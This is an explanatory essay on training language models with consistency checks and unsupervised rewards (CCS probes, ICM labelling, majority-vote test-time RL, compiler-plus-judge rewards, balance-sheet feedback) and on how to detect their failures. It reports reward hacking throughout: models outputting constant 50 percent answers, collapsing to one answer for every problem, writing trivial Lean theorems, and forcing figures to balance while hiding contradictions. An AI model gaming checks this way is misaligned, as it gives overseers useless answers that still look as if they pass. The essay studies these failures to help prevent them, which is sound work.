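Suppose a model gives a new drug a 70 percent chance of approval and a 40 percent chance of no approval. To make its forecasts coherent, the developer trains it with a reward for giving an event and its negation probabilities that add up to 100 percent. A model that forecasts well can earn the full reward, but so can one that answers 50 percent to every yes-or-no question. Always answering 50 percent also satisfies the rule that paraphrased questions should get the same answer, and it is much easier to learn than forecasting well, but it gives no information about whether the drug will be approved.

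If the developer adds a reward for confidence, the model can answer 0 percent to every question that contains the word "not" and 100 percent to every other question. The answers to a question and its negation are confident and still add up to 100 percent, but they are just as useless.

A check works better on a model that hasn't been trained to pass it, because many of that model's errors will happen to break the rule it tests. Training on the check makes all kinds of passing answers more common, including wrong ones. For example, the small models that Hemmer and colleagues trained on filtered receipts learned to produce amounts that add up, but they got hardly any more receipts right.

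### Searching for the truth inside a model

A model may have learned the right answer to a question and still output a wrong one, for instance because it imitates a common misconception. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Burns, Ye and colleagues tried to read the right answer from the model's activations, the numbers a network computes while it processes a text. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses no labelled answers.

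CCS takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and writes it out twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No". The language model processes both texts, and a probe, a very small classifier, turns the model's activations for each text into a probability that the text is true. Training changes only the probe. CCS first subtracts the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from the activations of each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts. Otherwise the probe could learn to recognise the last word, like the forecaster that looks for "not".

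Let p⁺ be the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text. Training looks for the probe with the lowest average loss, where the loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]².

The first term penalises violations of the negation rule, and the second penalises hedging.

| p⁺ | p⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
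| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Answering 0.5 to everything no longer gives the lowest loss. But the last two rows have the same loss, even though one has the wrong answer on whether cats are mammals. A probe that gets every question wrong therefore scores as well as one that gets every question right. Burns and colleagues reported whichever reading of the probe was more accurate, which requires known answers. They also describe a way to choose between the readings that, in principle, needs no labels.

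On ten sets of questions, CCS was right 71.2 percent of the time, averaged over five models. The models' own outputs were right 67.2 percent of the time after a correction for their bias towards one answer, and a probe trained on the right answers reached 83.7 percent. In one test, the prompt began with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but CCS scored 83.8 percent, compared with 82.1 before. At least in that model, the activations still contained information that the outputs no longer showed.

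### What else satisfies the negation rule

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies the rule as well as truth does. For example, let h be 1 if a question has an even number of letters and 0 if it doesn't. A probe that sets p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h makes the first term of the loss (h − h)² = 0, and the second term is also zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore gets a perfect score by reporting only whether the letter count is even. They also proved that, with a slightly corrected version of the loss, any probe can be changed to give any chosen set of answers without changing its loss.

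These theorems show that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also tested whether it does. They asked whether film reviews were positive or negative and added "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random. CCS then did no better than chance on the reviews, and in many runs its probe distinguished the two words perfectly. In a more realistic test, the prompt gave the opinion of Alice, whom it described as an expert everyone copies. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In a third test, the prompt described Alice's views only in general terms, and almost half of the CCS probes still learned her opinion on the questions those views affected.

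With ordinary prompts, the probes did predict the sentiment well, but the negation rule probably contributed little to this. A standard statistical method that has no consistency loss, and finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, is 97 to 98 percent as effective as CCS. Both methods seem to pick up whatever stands out. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) similarly argues that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the texts, and that CCS then relies on the next most prominent one being knowledge.

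More rules would help exclude some of these features. The words "Banana" and "Shed" appear at random, so a probe that tracks them would soon break the rule that "A and B" is true only if both A and B are. But a person's opinions can satisfy every rule of logic. If a model has learned what a typical expert believes, a probe for those beliefs can pass as many checks as a probe for the truth. On questions where the experts are wrong, an overseer who relies on the checks can't tell the two probes apart.

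### Labels that predict one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to solve this problem by adding a second requirement. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), uses a pretrained model, meaning one that has learned to predict text but has had no further training. It looks for a set of labels that the model finds mutually predictable. If the model sees all the other examples with their labels, it should give a high probability to the label of the remaining one. The score of a set of labels is

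α × (the sum of log P(label | its text and all the other labelled examples)) − the number of contradictions,

where α is a weight, usually 50. A contradiction occurs, for example, if two different answers to one maths problem both count as right.

In the paper's illustration, the model labels two pairs of statements as true or false. In the first pair, one statement says that lying is more harmless than honesty, and the other says the reverse. The second pair compares cheating on software tests with writing correct code in the same way. Exactly one statement in each pair must be true, so there are four logically consistent sets of labels. Mutual predictability favours the set that calls honesty and correct code more harmless, because those labels fit a single concept that the model has learned.

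Scoring labels by predictability alone can also favor wrong ones. If ten statements are all labeled "true", the model may give each label a probability of 0.99, so the log probabilities add up to about −0.1. If the correct labels each get 0.9, the sum is about −1.05, which is a worse score. The logical rules are meant to exclude such uniform labels.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long, so a program searches step by step. It starts with random labels on about eight examples. At each step it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and repairs any contradictions by comparing the permitted combinations. The program keeps the change if the score rises, and sometimes even if it falls, so that it can escape a bad start. With the published settings, the program at first has about a 61 percent chance of keeping a change that lowers the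 score by 5. After 2,500 steps, the chance is only about 1 percent.

Wen and colleagues then trained Llama models on the resulting labels. The table shows the accuracy on new examples, in percent.

| Task | Trained on reference labels | Trained on GPT-4o's labels | Trained on ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution right? | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true or a common misconception? | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
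| Which response is more helpful and harmless? | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Which blog post did a man write? | 80.5 | 77.0 | 79.7 |

The reference labels for comparing responses are single human judgments, which are often unreliable. On the blog posts, human judges' labels never contradicted one another, but only 60 percent were right.

Wen and colleagues also trained an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet, using a reward model (a model that scores responses) trained on ICM's labels. The assistant scored about as well on average as one trained with human labels, better on chat and safety and worse on maths and code. But the scores came from Anthropic's production reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so they measure agreement with another model's preferences.

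These results are much stronger than those of CCS, but ICM can find only concepts that stand out to the pretrained model. Wen and colleagues showed this with a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than random guessing, because coherence could not reveal that preference.

The logical rules matter less to ICM than its name suggests. Without them, accuracy on the misconceptions fell only moderately, although on the comparison of responses the labels almost always collapsed into a single answer. Wen and colleagues credit mutual predictability with most of the success. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers an explanation. It measures coherence by how probable a whole set of answers is under the pretrained model, and proves that increasing coherence works when that model already approximates the process that produced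 the data well. ICM can then bring out what the model learned in pretraining, but it cannot correct a mistake the model learned just as firmly.

One of Wen and colleagues' experiments fits this. ICM's labels worked substantially better than equally accurate labels with random errors. They suspect this is because ICM's labels match the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's remaining errors probably match it too, and further coherence checks would be unlikely to find them.

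### Rewarding the majority answer

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training makes the attempts that earn a reward more likely. On a maths problem, an attempt normally earns the reward by matching the right answer. *TTRL* (2025) instead rewards every attempt that matches the model's most common answer to that problem.

Training a model to give consistent answers can raise its accuracy even though it receives no new information. Suppose a model is right in 60 percent of its attempts at each of 80 problems. On each of another 20, it is right in only 20 percent of its attempts, and one wrong answer is more common than the right one. Its overall accuracy is 52 percent. If training makes it always give its most common answer, it gets all of the first 80 problems right, and its accuracy rises to 80 percent. But it now always fails the other 20, which it used to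 solve sometimes.

The outcome therefore depends on how often the majority is right. In Ding's test on graduate-level science questions, GPT-4.1's most common answer was wrong 52 percent of the time, and the vote would have rewarded those wrong answers.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, followed such training for longer. Their 7-billion-parameter model answered each problem 32 times, and they tested it on competition problems outside the training set. With two of the three training sets, the model matched the best results of training with correct answers. With each of the three, its peak accuracy was about double that of the original model.

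On the third set, which has 17,398 mostly competition-level problems, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps, at 75 percent of the final accuracy reached by training with the correct answers. Accuracy then collapsed, while the model's reward suddenly rose. Its responses became essentially random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. The same thing happened on one of the other sets when training continued for more than two passes through the data. As Shafayat and colleagues point out, giving the same answer to every problem earns the highest possible reward, because all 32 attempts at each problem agree.

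The collapse is easy to notice because the reward jumped, and so did a measure of how far the model's word probabilities had moved from those of the original model. An overseer can monitor both without knowing the right answers. A model that slowly becomes certain of wrong answers to particular problems may give no such signal, since its reward rises just as it would if the answers were right.

Later work has concentrated on this less obvious failure. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how, when a popular wrong answer wins the vote, rewarding it increases its share of the next vote. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that voting discards information. With 32 attempts, a 17-to-15 majority produces the same label as a unanimous vote, though it is far less certain.

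Researchers have proposed several fixes. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks, for each problem, how large the majority is and how often the leading answer has changed recently. Frequent changes are a useful warning, but a stable majority can still be wrong. *Co-rewarding* (2025) takes the reward from another view of the problem and separates it from the model being trained. This makes training more stable, but a model that gave the same answer to every problem would still be consistent across views.

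*Tool Verification* uses an outside tool to check the answers before the vote, so a popular wrong answer can lose. This is the most promising of the three because the tool's result doesn't depend on what the model usually answers, but it only works on problems that a tool can check. In November 2026, *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* still called it an obstacle that there was no formal account of when majority answers are reliable.

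### A reward made of two checks

Huang and colleagues developed a system for translating mathematics into Lean and avoided a collapse by combining two checks that fail in different ways. A translation earns a reward of 1 only if the Lean compiler accepts it and a language model judges that it means the same as the original. They trained the system on 859 mathematical statements without their correct translations.

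Huang and colleagues also tried each check alone. With only the compiler, the system learned to write the same irrelevant theorem for every problem. In their example, the theorem consists only of the word "False". The compiler accepted all of these translations, since it tests only whether the text is valid Lean. With only the language model's judgment, the system copied the original English into its output. The language model accepted 75 percent of these translations, but none passed both checks.

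With both checks, the share of translations that passed rose from 4.0 to 26.2 percent on undergraduate problems that were also in the training set, and from 2.4 to 9.6 percent on new textbook problems. To test the judge's reliability, Huang and colleagues measured its recall (the share of correct translations it accepts) and its specificity (the share of deliberately faulty ones it rejects). DeepSeek-V3 judged translations during training, and the smaller Qwen2.5-7B judged them in the final tests.

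| Judge | Problems | Recall | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | School and contest | 88.5% | 98.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Undergraduate | 76.8% | 93.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | School and contest | 87.3% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Undergraduate | 78.6% | 79.7% |

Early in training, most translations are faulty, so most of the rewards can go to faulty translations even at a specificity of 93.5 percent. Suppose 1,000 translations of undergraduate problems compile and 50 of them are correct. DeepSeek-V3 would accept about 38 of the correct ones and 61 of the faulty ones.

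Training can still work in this case, because a correct translation is about twelve times as likely to earn a reward as a faulty one. But the judge might nearly always accept one particular kind of faulty translation. That kind could be too rare at first to affect the measured specificity much, and training would then make it common. The figures in the table are averages over planted errors, so they can't rule this out.

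Huang and colleagues therefore reviewed a sample by hand. Of the new system's translations that compiled, they found 38.8 percent correct, while the judge model, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 50.4 percent. For an older system trained differently, the figures were 25.0 and 37.4 percent. The judge model overrated both systems by about 12 points, so the improvement was about as large by human judgment as by the model's. This is good evidence that the new system hadn't learned to exploit the judge model, at least after this fairly short training.

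### Making the books balance

Even without training, feedback from a check can make a model more likely to pass it. *FinBalance* tested this on its bundles of invoices, bank statements and contracts. A program recalculated the balance sheet from the model's own bookkeeping entries and showed the model where its reported balance sheet differed, for instance that current assets were 2,800 dollars too low. The model then had one chance to revise its answer, without being shown any correct figures.

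For three models, the share of exactly correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. Many of these models' errors had been in the final addition, and this feedback is well suited to correcting those.

But 23 of the bundles contained documents that contradicted one another, such as an invoice whose total didn't match its line items. The right response was to report the contradiction and leave the balance sheet blank. With the feedback, Gemini 3 Flash correctly identified the contradiction in 3 fewer of these bundles (a fall of 13 percentage points), Qwen 3 235B in 4 fewer (17 points) and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 12 fewer (52 points). With so few bundles, the smallest fall could easily be due to chance.

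If a model missed the contradiction at first, the feedback showed only that its figures disagreed. The model then tended to make the figures agree instead of checking whether the documents could be reconciled at all. Rewarding balanced books in training would probably create the same pressure over thousands of examples. A developer could counter it by including many document bundles that don't balance and rewarding the model for reporting the imbalance.

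### Keeping some evidence out of training

The obvious remedy is to train on some rules and test on others. If a model has become better at forecasting, it should also do better on rules it wasn't trained on. ArbitrageForecaster would have failed this test, because adjusting for negation more than doubled its violations of the conditional rule.

A held-out rule is useful only if the model's shortcut violates it. A forecaster that answers 50 percent to everything passes both the negation check it trained on and a held-out paraphrase check, but it fails the conditional rule. Testing for a model that gives the same answer to every problem requires pairs of problems with different answers. For a probe, the test can be a planted distraction, such as Alice's opinion. Farquhar and colleagues propose such sanity checks for any new method of this kind.

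A model trained on a fixed set of test questions may have memorised answers that pass. Developers can avoid this by using new questions. *FinBalance* comes with a generator that can produce new bundles of documents with known answers, so a developer never has to reuse a bundle. But new questions don't help against a trick that works on all of them, such as giving both a statement and its negation a probability of 50 percent.

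A small set of questions with known answers, sometimes called anchors, can catch tricks of that kind. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using such a set to decide when to stop training, which would have preserved the peak accuracy on their third problem set. A hundred random questions are enough to reveal a collapse, because the standard error of the measured accuracy is at most five percentage points, but too few to detect a slow decline of two or three points. A single labelled question can also indicate whether a high score from a CCS probe means true or false, although a few more would be safer.

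Putting anchors into the reward itself takes more of them than one might expect. Suppose the labelled problems account for a share w of the reward. A model that gives one answer to everything earns the full reward on the unlabelled problems and practically nothing on the labelled ones, so it gets 1 − w. Now suppose an ordinary model agrees with its own majority 70 percent of the time and is right 60 percent of the time. It gets

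0.7(1 − w) + 0.6w = 0.7 − 0.1w.

With w = 0.1, the constant answer scores 0.90 and the ordinary model 0.69. The constant answer scores higher until w reaches one third. If a model can tell the labelled problems from the others, it could also learn to solve the labelled ones and give the constant answer to the rest.

The strictest remedy is never to train on the checks. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) warns that several kinds of failure can stay hidden while a model's internal reward rises, and argues for preserving evidence independent of the training process. But developers who never train on the checks would give up gains like those Shafayat and colleagues measured before the collapse.

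Developers can still train models on some checks, because the danger depends on how many wrong answers a check allows. Only the correct product of two matrices reliably passes Freivalds' test, so a model trained on it must be right to earn the reward consistently, provided that it can't predict or tamper with the random digits. The negation rule allows countless wrong answers, so it is a poor reward but still a useful test.

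Even a check that is not part of the reward can lose its value if developers keep changing the training until a model passes. Suppose a held-out check passes 10 percent of bad models, and a developer tries 20 versions that are all bad. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. A developer who reports that a model passed should therefore also report how many earlier versions failed.
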